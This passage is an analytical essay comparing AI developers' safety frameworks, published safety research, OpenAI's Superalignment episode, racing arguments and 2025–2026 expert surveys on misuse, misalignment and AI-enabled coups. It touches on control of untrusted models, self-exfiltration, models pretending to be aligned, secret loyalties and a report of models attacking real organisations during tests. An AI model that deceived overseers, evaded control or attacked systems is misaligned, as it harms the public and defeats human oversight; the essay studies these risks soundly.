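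In *Anthropic*, a page of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay hardly discussed anyone's incentives. He thought founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a promise to resist those incentives needed much more justification.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) warned that AI much smarter than people could disempower humanity or even cause its extinction. The company set up a team to solve the problem within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Other teams would continue to work on misuse.

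Shah and colleagues gave misuse and misalignment about equal weight in their 2025 plan for Google DeepMind. They concentrated on harms too severe for a developer to wait until they happen before preparing, and on dangers from capabilities they could already foresee. They left new risks from superintelligence, the main concern of OpenAI's team, for later work. They also noted that routes to catastrophe can combine, for example if a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help smuggle its weights out of the company.

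These statements differ in date and purpose, so comparisons between them are imperfect. Google DeepMind's came two years after the others, when models could do more to help an attacker, so its greater attention to misuse may reflect the date as much as the company's priorities. OpenAI's announcement also advertised jobs to machine-learning researchers, who would be more useful against misalignment than against bioterrorism.

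### How a threshold commits money

A safety framework turns a developer's concern about catastrophe into spending on tests and safeguards. The developer works out how a person or an AI system could cause a catastrophe and which capability this would require. It then designs tests for that capability and decides what result will trigger safeguards. It pays for the tests whenever it builds a major new model, and for the safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. Shah and colleagues recommend forecasting when a model will reach the threshold, because safeguards take time to prepare.

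A developer's beliefs matter most when it chooses the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. After that, its spending depends largely on what its models can do. Two companies might put the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted biological attack at 1% and 30%, but if both have adopted the same threshold and built models that reach it, both are committed to the same safeguards.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. This table compares the subjects of the three companies' thresholds in the first and later versions.

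| Developer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: help with catastrophic misuse; early signs of autonomy | July 2026: known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types of these weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | 2023: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
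| Google DeepMind | 2024: biological threats; cyberattacks; autonomy; AI research | September 2025: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control |

All versions cover both misuse and the capabilities that would make a misaligned system dangerous. Someone who read only the 2023 statements would have expected Anthropic and OpenAI to focus more on misalignment.

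Misuse may be so prominent because it is easier to test for than bad goals. A biologist can ask a model for help with a dangerous procedure and grade the answer. A capable system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well during a test, so developers look for capabilities that would make bad goals dangerous, such as working for long periods without supervision or doing AI research.

The threshold for AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to more than one route to catastrophe. Under the version in force since July 2026, the company would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automated research. At that point, the policy recommends protection against thieves backed by powerful states, models with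 dangerous goals, and malicious insiders, including a company's own chief executive. Controls on a chief executive make sense if the fear is that people will use AI to take over.

The later policy also commits Anthropic to less. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It promises to keep its existing protections against helping with known types of chemical and biological weapons. For much of the rest, it publishes goals and reports its progress but does not treat the goals as firm commitments. A policy can therefore list more thresholds while the spending it requires becomes less certain.

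### A biology threshold and a cyber threshold

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could do this. That July OpenAI made a similar decision about biological risks from ChatGPT agent, a system that could carry out tasks on a computer.

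Anthropic had described its planned safeguards in October 2024, which gives some idea of how much work the threshold would require. AI classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, though vetted partners might get looser restrictions. A cheap model could then scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. If someone found a way round the protections, staff would patch it and retrain the classifiers. To protect the model weights, the company planned to require more than one person's approval for access, plant fake weights as bait for intruders and search its offices for listening devices.

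Eight days before the release, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet. The standard already did not require protection against insiders working for highly sophisticated states. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and described the change as a minor revision. Whatever the reason, the change shows that a developer that writes its own rule can reduce its obligations shortly before the rule takes effect.

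OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls.

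In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities. Two days after the designation, OpenAI began a limited release, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Most of these measures restrict what people can do with the model, as the protections for Claude Opus 4 did. OpenAI's internal controls are harder to assign to one route, because a criminal who stole Astra might use it to break into well-defended systems, and a misaligned Astra might do so on its own.

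Different companies could have different obligations for the same model. Anthropic's July 2026 table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it would not require Anthropic to restrict a model like Astra for cyber capability alone, though Anthropic could still choose to do so.

Thresholds for misalignment have led to a different kind of work. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of AI research ability that would require the company to make a detailed case that it had addressed the risks of misaligned goals. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous Opus. Such a report takes skilled staff time but probably costs far less than filtering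 millions of conversations, so the number of thresholds is a poor guide to how a company divides its spending.

### What the companies published

The three companies' published research is further evidence of their priorities. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the companies' websites and a preprint archive for papers on developing AI that is unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. They found 80 published between January 2022 and July 2024. From the archive, they included only papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They used titles and abstracts to assign each paper to the research area that fitted it best. They also judged whether each kind of work would make the companies' products more useful.

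| Research area | Papers | Share | Likely effect on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Large benefit |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect but possibly large benefit |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Allows higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | May help developers improve models |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Could make systems less useful |
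| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Large benefit |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little benefit for now |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Little benefit |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little benefit |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Useful as AI agents spread |

Research on human feedback aims to train systems on people's judgments, including judgments of work too difficult for people to assess unaided. Robustness research tries to keep systems reliable when they receive unusual or hostile inputs. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a model. "Model organisms" are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem safely. Delaney and colleagues also looked for research on controlling untrusted AI, which tries to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned, but found none.

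If we count robustness and safety evaluations as serving both routes, unlearning as serving mainly misuse, and everything else as serving mainly misalignment, then 59 papers (74%) fall under misalignment and two under misuse alone. This division is rough, because training on human feedback, counted here under misalignment, also teaches models to refuse criminal requests. Even so, the counts fit what Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2023 better than the companies' safety frameworks do.

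However, published papers probably understate work on misuse. Delaney and colleagues left out research on protecting systems already in use, making models harder to steal and using AI to strengthen society's defences. They also warned that companies may keep robustness research secret to avoid helping attackers. Engineers who build filters against bioweapons requests may also publish fewer papers than interpretability researchers.

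The count also depends on what each company calls a paper. *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* included Anthropic's interpretability updates because the company's website linked to them as papers, one of the mapping's contributors explained in a discussion of it. Google DeepMind may have had a higher bar for calling something a paper. Counting this way could exaggerate both the amount of interpretability research and Anthropic's share of it, which was roughly two-thirds in the mapping.

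A later and broader count also found an emphasis on alignment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. Its sample covered the same three companies as well as Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Universities produced much more of the influential work on ethics and bias than companies did.

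Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers about spam, phishing, misinformation and disinformation, which are everyday examples of misuse or closely related to it. After adjusting for how many authors each institution contributed, they found 53 such papers from universities and eight from companies. Companies were underrepresented, since universities had published only a little more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall (3,578 against 1,527). Yet Strauss and colleagues thought that when companies disclosed risks, the companies concentrated almost exclusively on malicious use. The companies therefore emphasised different routes in their public warnings and their published research.

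The larger sample also has problems. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers, and their data lacked proper citation figures for an OpenAI paper, with about 13,000 citations, on training models to follow instructions. They counted far more kinds of reliability research than Delaney and colleagues did, so comparing the two sets of figures cannot show how priorities changed between 2024 and 2025.

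Finke, in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, ending in 2025. The share about safety had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, so the fall there may show only that the company started announcing other things on its main site. Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, and that all three companies keep most research on improving their main models private.

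### Safety research that improves the product

If companies fund safety research mainly because it improves their products, the areas that improve products most should have the most papers. Research on human feedback fits this prediction well. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, and human feedback teaches it to answer instead. Feedback also makes offensive replies less likely, which protects the company's reputation.

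Anthropic acknowledges this overlap. It separates "alignment capabilities", new ways of making models helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which tests whether those methods really work. It says alignment capabilities are often economically valuable, and argues that this may encourage developers to invest more in safety. It also rejects the view that research stops being about safety once it makes money. A company worried about safety and one interested only in sales would both have reason to fund work on human feedback, so the 31 papers are weak evidence of either motive.

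Research with little commercial benefit is a better test of why developers choose their topics. Up to July 2024 the companies published almost nothing on power-seeking, model organisms or control. Delaney and colleagues thought work on power-seeking might make a system less able to pursue goals on its own, an ability customers want in an AI agent. They also suggested that a company might avoid research on model organisms because evidence of deception could lead to regulation or make the company easier to sue. These gaps favour the commercial explanation over the idea that developers study whatever frightens them most.

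Other results fit that explanation less well. Honest AI would be very useful to customers but had only three papers, and multi-agent safety had none. Interpretability had 19 papers, although its commercial benefits were mostly indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain this. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had worked on interpretability for years before the company existed, so existing skills explain the company's interpretability work at least as well as fear of a catastrophe does.

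Delaney and colleagues also expected companies' incentive to study model organisms to grow little. Yet the Anthropic posts that a reader listed as missing from Finke's count include work on a model organism for practising audits and on preventing models from pretending to be aligned during training. Shah and colleagues also made system-level control their second line of defence at Google DeepMind. This is some evidence that belief can lead companies to do work with little obvious commercial value. But more capable models also made these problems easier to study, so researchers could have moved into the area without their fears changing.

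Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk for the neglect of problems in deployed products, but their data cannot distinguish between the two causes. They found only six company papers on subjects such as persuasion, addictive design and sycophancy (models flattering their users). A company might avoid these subjects because the findings could embarrass it, or because its researchers consider them less important than catastrophic risks. The commercial explanation is stronger for persuasion, because OpenAI's first safety framework listed persuasion as a potentially catastrophic danger.

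The mix of research could also affect misuse directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, and they consider robustness, control and good governance essential to preventing misuse. If they are right, the companies concentrated on the kind of work most likely to involve this tradeoff and published much less on the technical work that avoids it.

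### The promise to Superalignment

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment research, ran the company's Superalignment team. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, a goal Leike called ambitious in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and use many copies of it to work on alignment. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods could detect them.

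AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that, according to Leike, most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one. The computing pledge was therefore a better sign of a change in priorities than the number of staff. Leike said at the time that the pledged 20% was "not a small amount".

The promise was smaller than it may have sounded. OpenAI offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, not 20% of whatever it would have later. As a hypothetical example, if it had secured 100 units by then and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years, the pledge would amount to 20 of 1,500 units, or about 1.3%. Any fixed pledge from a fast-growing company would similarly shrink as a share of its computing power.

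Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never given the team the computing power it promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team, which had lasted about ten months, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

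The episode is strong evidence that a company's announced priorities can differ from its spending. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders never believed in the danger. They may have feared misalignment but expected superintelligence later than the team did, or decided after ChatGPT's success that the computers were more valuable for other work. Internal politics may also have mattered. Sutskever helped the board remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and lost his board seat when Altman returned a few days later. People who leave a company after a dispute can give one-sided accounts, but bias is a less likely explanation for the reports of missing computers because six sources agreed.

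There is also no clear evidence that the money moved from accidents to misuse. Superalignment competed for resources with products as well as with other safety teams, so its failure is stronger evidence of how OpenAI ranked safety research against growth than of which route to catastrophe its leaders considered more likely.

### Whether to race

Beliefs about the route could also affect how fast a company develops AI, which may matter more than how it divides its safety budget. A developer that mainly fears what others would do with powerful AI has a reason to build it first, if it trusts itself more than its rivals. It could then build defences before anyone used a similar system to attack or seize power. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way in 2015 when they decided to compete with Google. A developer that mainly fears accidents has a reason to go slowly, because this leaves more time to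 find and fix mistakes.

The argument for racing depends on whether racing reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse by more than it increases the risk of a catastrophic accident. Suppose racing raises a developer's chance of leading from 30% to 60%, and the developer expects a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse if it leads and a 20% chance if somebody else does. If it goes slowly, the chance of catastrophic misuse is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20%, or 15.5%. If it races, the chance is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%, which is 4.5 percentage points lower. The developer should therefore race only if haste adds less than 4.5 points to the chance of a catastrophic accident.

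The benefit of speeding up disappears if the developer trusts its rivals as much as itself, or if they speed up equally in response. In the second case, everyone's chance of leading stays the same, but everyone has less time to prevent accidents. Each company may sincerely think it is the most responsible, but they cannot all be right, and the belief is convenient for any company that wants to grow. This is the kind of structural risk Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, even though fear of misuse starts the race.

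The case for racing also depends on who might misuse the technology. Getting ahead of a hostile government or an untrustworthy company might deny it a decisive lead. It does much less to stop a terrorist, who needs only access to a sufficiently capable model, whoever built it. Racing could give that terrorist access sooner, through a public release or stolen weights. Someone who mainly fears biological attacks by small groups could therefore favour slowing down for the same reason as someone who fears accidents.

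Fear of accidents can also justify racing. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the most serious alignment problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed access to the largest models. It acknowledged that this could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic added that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

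This argument is strongest if a pause would not affect anyone else. But a pause by a leading company might persuade rivals or governments to act. Rivals often learn from the most advanced models, so a company that keeps going may help careless ones catch up. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in concluding that it should continue. Still, its argument shows that a belief about accidents does not determine how fast a developer should go, because a company that expects a catastrophic accident at a careless rival can reason the same way as one that expects a rival to misuse AI.

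The disagreement about speed depends heavily on whether developers can trust one another to slow down. Anthropic has promised to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It would then have to do more to prevent both accidents and misuse, even if its view of which was more likely had not changed.

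## Which risks and which research experts put first, 2025–2026

Papers and safety frameworks show what a few companies chose to do. Between December 2024 and July 2026, four surveys collected the views of a wider range of people, including academics, leaders of safety organisations and American national security officials. The surveys differ in whether they covered beliefs, priorities or both.

### Which risks experts expect to be worst

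For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The survey mainly measured beliefs. It covered 24 risks, and experts rated only those they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100B in financial losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. This is a much lower threshold than human extinction. Experts gave one set of estimates for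 business as usual and another for a world where governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
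| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% for misalignment comes from adding back the eight-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The order of the risks is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap.

The top risk, dangerous capabilities, covers several routes to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues took their categories from an existing catalogue of AI risks, which defines this one as AI systems gaining abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. The harm may come from malicious people, a misaligned system or an unintended failure. Harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon belongs under weapons and cyberattacks instead, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some cases, such as AI helping someone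 make a biological weapon, could plausibly fit both categories. Dangerous capabilities also overlaps with misalignment, which includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. An expert who fears only terrorists and one who fears only misaligned systems could therefore both give dangerous capabilities their highest rating.

Power centralisation is also broader than AI-enabled human takeover. It covers any concentration of power and resources among people with access to powerful AI, so an expert might have been thinking of a dictator or of a few companies taking most of the economic gains.

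The closest comparison between misuse and accidents is 21% for weapons and cyberattacks against about 17% for misalignment. With equal tractability and no other funders, the allocation model used earlier would split a $100M budget into $55M for misuse and $45M for accidents. Using the figures with mitigations, the split would be almost the same, at $57M and $43M. The comparison is rough because different groups rated the two risks. Eighty-four experts claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 in misalignment, and people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

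The falls in experts' risk estimates under mitigation may be evidence about tractability. Experts may think that mitigations work better against the risks whose estimates fell most. They may also know that work on those risks has already begun, or the highest estimates may have had the most room to fall. Saeri and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also did not ask experts which measures would work or what those would cost.

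Written comments suggest why experts disagreed. On misalignment, some argued that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from the values people put into it. Others thought deceptive abilities were already well established and doubted that existing safeguards would be enough. Field found a similar division between "tool" and "agent" views among machine-learning researchers. On power centralisation, one expert argued that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means. Saeri and colleagues agree that problems like this call for competition policy and labour protections more than for developers' safety teams.

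#### Severity and concern

In a separate question that came closer to measuring priorities, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. Even the leading choice got only about twice the 12.5% expected if every expert had picked three risks at random.

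The two rankings differ most for overreliance on AI, which came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Experts rated severity only within their own fields but could name any risk as a concern, so different people were answering the two questions. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may come to mind because they are prominent, or that the severity scale misses some of what people care about. A risk that does moderate harm every day could also concern someone a great deal without being likely to kill a million people. Naming a risk as a concern doesn't show that an expert would prioritize spending on it.

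### What specialists would research next

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about research priorities and tractability. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on a scale from 1 to 5, and 53 responded, rating only the areas they knew.

Experts rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10B of economic damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10M over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

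| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
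| 5 | Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 15 | Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| 58 | Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training reaches a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Tests related to misuse ranked second and fifth, and a test mainly related to misalignment ranked third, only 0.03 points behind the second. The divide between practical and theoretical work was larger than the one between misuse and misalignment. Testing and monitoring took most of the top places, and the theory of how neural networks learn took the last three.

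Tractability strongly affected some ranks. Only two areas scored higher on importance than access control, but it ranked 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10M over two years would achieve much. A funder with $100M and ten years might rank access control near the top. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger, longer programmes for AI-specific security.

The score resembles p × t in the allocation model, but nobody can use it to calculate a budget. Respondents were rating their agreement, not estimating probabilities, so an importance score of 4 does not mean twice the benefit of a 2. The survey is a good measure of priorities, but it reveals little about beliefs about routes because respondents did not say which route to catastrophe they had in mind.

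The specialists' preferences differ from what the companies had been publishing. Delaney, Guest and Williams counted papers up to July 2024 and found that research on human feedback had the largest share, at 39%. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues ranked several methods for extending human supervision much lower, with debate between models at 32nd, recursive reward modelling (using AI to help people evaluate other AI) at 63rd and training on AI-generated feedback at 69th. They ranked controlling untrusted models 15th, although the earlier count had found no company papers on it. The categories don't match exactly, but the contrast fits the view that companies favoured research that improved their products. It also fits a simpler explanation, that specialists thought an extra $10M would achieve more in areas where less work had been done.

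Many of the exact ranks depend on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If one of them had rated these tests one point lower, the tests would have fallen from second to fifth. The sixth-ranked area, finding dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed or that models might conceal, deserves more weight because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

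O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 research areas that received too few ratings, including methods of preventing AI from concentrating power. Too few specialists felt able to judge that research, so the missing ratings are not evidence that they considered a human takeover unlikely or unimportant. The survey also excluded policy because it was limited to technical work.

### Safety leaders and human takeover

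AI-enabled human takeover was the clearest priority among attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. The organisers surveyed attendees in February, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, at 25%. The organisers did not ask people to divide this figure among routes.

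Respondents were asked whether the community working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on making the long-term future good, beyond mere survival, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, which is surprising given how worried the group was about AI.

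The overall result for misalignment doesn't show how opinions differed by timeline. The organisers asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misalignment, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. Perhaps those with short timelines thought too little time was left to solve alignment. They also tended to give higher estimates of overall risk, but the correlation between date and risk estimate was only −0.25, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

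#### The case for worrying about coups

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for very capable AI, set out the case for worrying about human takeover in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Anyone who tries to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

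Forethought's researchers described several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. People at an AI company could give its systems secret loyalties, which would remain hidden when governments and armies adopted the systems. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalties on. The leaders of an AI project could keep its best systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design before anyone else had comparable systems.

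Alignment alone does not help against coups carried out with AI, so the proposed remedies include rules against AI helping with them, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems so that no small group has them to itself. Some of this work would also help against accidents. An auditor who can find a loyalty a developer hid in a model may also be able to find a harmful goal the model acquired by accident.

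The argument depends on AI being able to replace people in armies and ministries as well as offices. The company scenarios also require one group to get far enough ahead that others cannot use their own AI to stop it. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky, that many organisations would probably advance together, applies here too, but less so to a head of state, who already commands an army and might only need its new systems to obey him personally. Saeri and colleagues cite a related argument that strikes, consumer choice and voting gradually lose their force as AI replaces human labour and judgment.

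#### Whose priorities were they?

Critics questioned whether the survey measured the views of the field or of the people chosen to attend. One objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, then presented the poll as what leaders thought. He said the organisers had also given attendees memos promoting work on human takeover, which were widely read and written by prominent members of the same group. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed five groups he thought were distinct from the dominant one, including academic machine-learning researchers, MIRI and its allies, and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of these had been reasonably well represented.

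One of the organisers conceded that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some attendees had answered the survey after reading those memos. But he thought many had probably answered before engaging with them. He pointed out that the organisers had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes, and that memos calling for more attention to the dangers of aligned AI had done well. The survey had also come partly from existing disagreements about how the community divided its resources.

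The votes do not settle the matter, since attendees may have voted for these memos because they already agreed with them or because respected colleagues wrote them. Comparing people who answered before the memos appeared with those who answered afterwards would be a better test, but the organiser said he did not have full data on the timing. That comparison would also not correct for who was invited.

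The question about the margin was also ambiguous. Some attendees may have assumed that total resources could grow, and chosen "more" for everything they thought important. Others may have assumed a fixed total, in which case more for one problem means less for another. Two people with the same priorities could therefore answer differently, one giving misalignment +1 and the other −1. Under the second reading, the result is weak evidence of how attendees would divide the whole budget. Suppose misalignment work receives $80M and human takeover work $5M. A funder could double the smaller sum by cutting the larger one by about 6%, and would still spend 7.5 times as much on misalignment. That funder could answer "much more" for human takeover and "less" for misalignment while believing that misalignment is by far the more likely route to catastrophe.

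Some respondents reasoned from neglectedness in this way in their comments. One said the answers were mainly about which problems seemed most neglected. Another argued that the community should spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism than on authoritarian takeover, because they expected national security agencies to deal with bioterrorism but thought those agencies were more likely to cause a takeover.

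The 58 respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. The ranking fits the concern about human takeover, since technical research alone cannot determine who controls a system. It may also reflect what the field already had. There was broad agreement in the summit memos that AI safety was short of talented people, not money, and one respondent thought that most existing fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies.

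### How national security practitioners rank the threats

If AI safety leaders leave bioterrorism to national security agencies, it matters whether people in those agencies consider it a priority. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and asked about beliefs and priorities.

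Respondents ranked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security, and 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example with biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation followed at 51%, then security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39% each.

Although ceding agency ranked low, respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. One in four saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

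The ranking and the probabilities are compatible because they measure different things. AI could operate outside human control for a while without causing a catastrophe, whereas adversarial misuse by definition involves someone trying to do harm. Respondents were also ranking threats to one country, and many of them have jobs that involve thinking about that country's enemies, so their answers could reflect their profession as well as their view of how a worldwide catastrophe would happen.

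Falling behind rival countries was not among the four threats that respondents cited most often. They did worry that adversaries' AI could erode America's technological superiority, and 54% thought that AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. In written answers, some emphasised winning the competition, while others preferred to put resources into arms control even if that meant less capability. Overall, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that respondents leaned towards caution when balancing speed against safety.

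Experts ranked misuse first for AI in general, but not for warfare or nuclear weapons. Respondents ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, which is close to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. On nuclear weapons, respondents feared an accidental outcome more than an adversarial one, and 96% said that a human must make any decision to use these weapons.

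Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, so the sample probably overrepresents people already interested in AI risk. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which gave out Musk's 2015 grants and campaigns against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. Respondents saw the possible threats in a fixed order, which may have affected the ranking. The survey closed just before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests, and respondents might have ranked loss of control differently a month later.

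### Beliefs and funding choices in the same person

To find out whether beliefs about the route to an AI catastrophe affect funding priorities, researchers would need data on both from the same people. Each of the four surveys provides only part of that data.

| Survey | Beliefs about routes | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Estimates for 24 overlapping risks | Top three concerns, with no question about funding |
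| O'Brien and colleagues | None | Importance and tractability of technical research |
| Summit on Existential Security | Overall risk only | Resources for each problem and field |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Estimates for loss of control and global catastrophe | Ranked threats and policy priorities |

No published study appears to compare the probabilities a person assigns to different routes to catastrophe with what that person funds or would fund. The 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers collected those probabilities but not funding choices.

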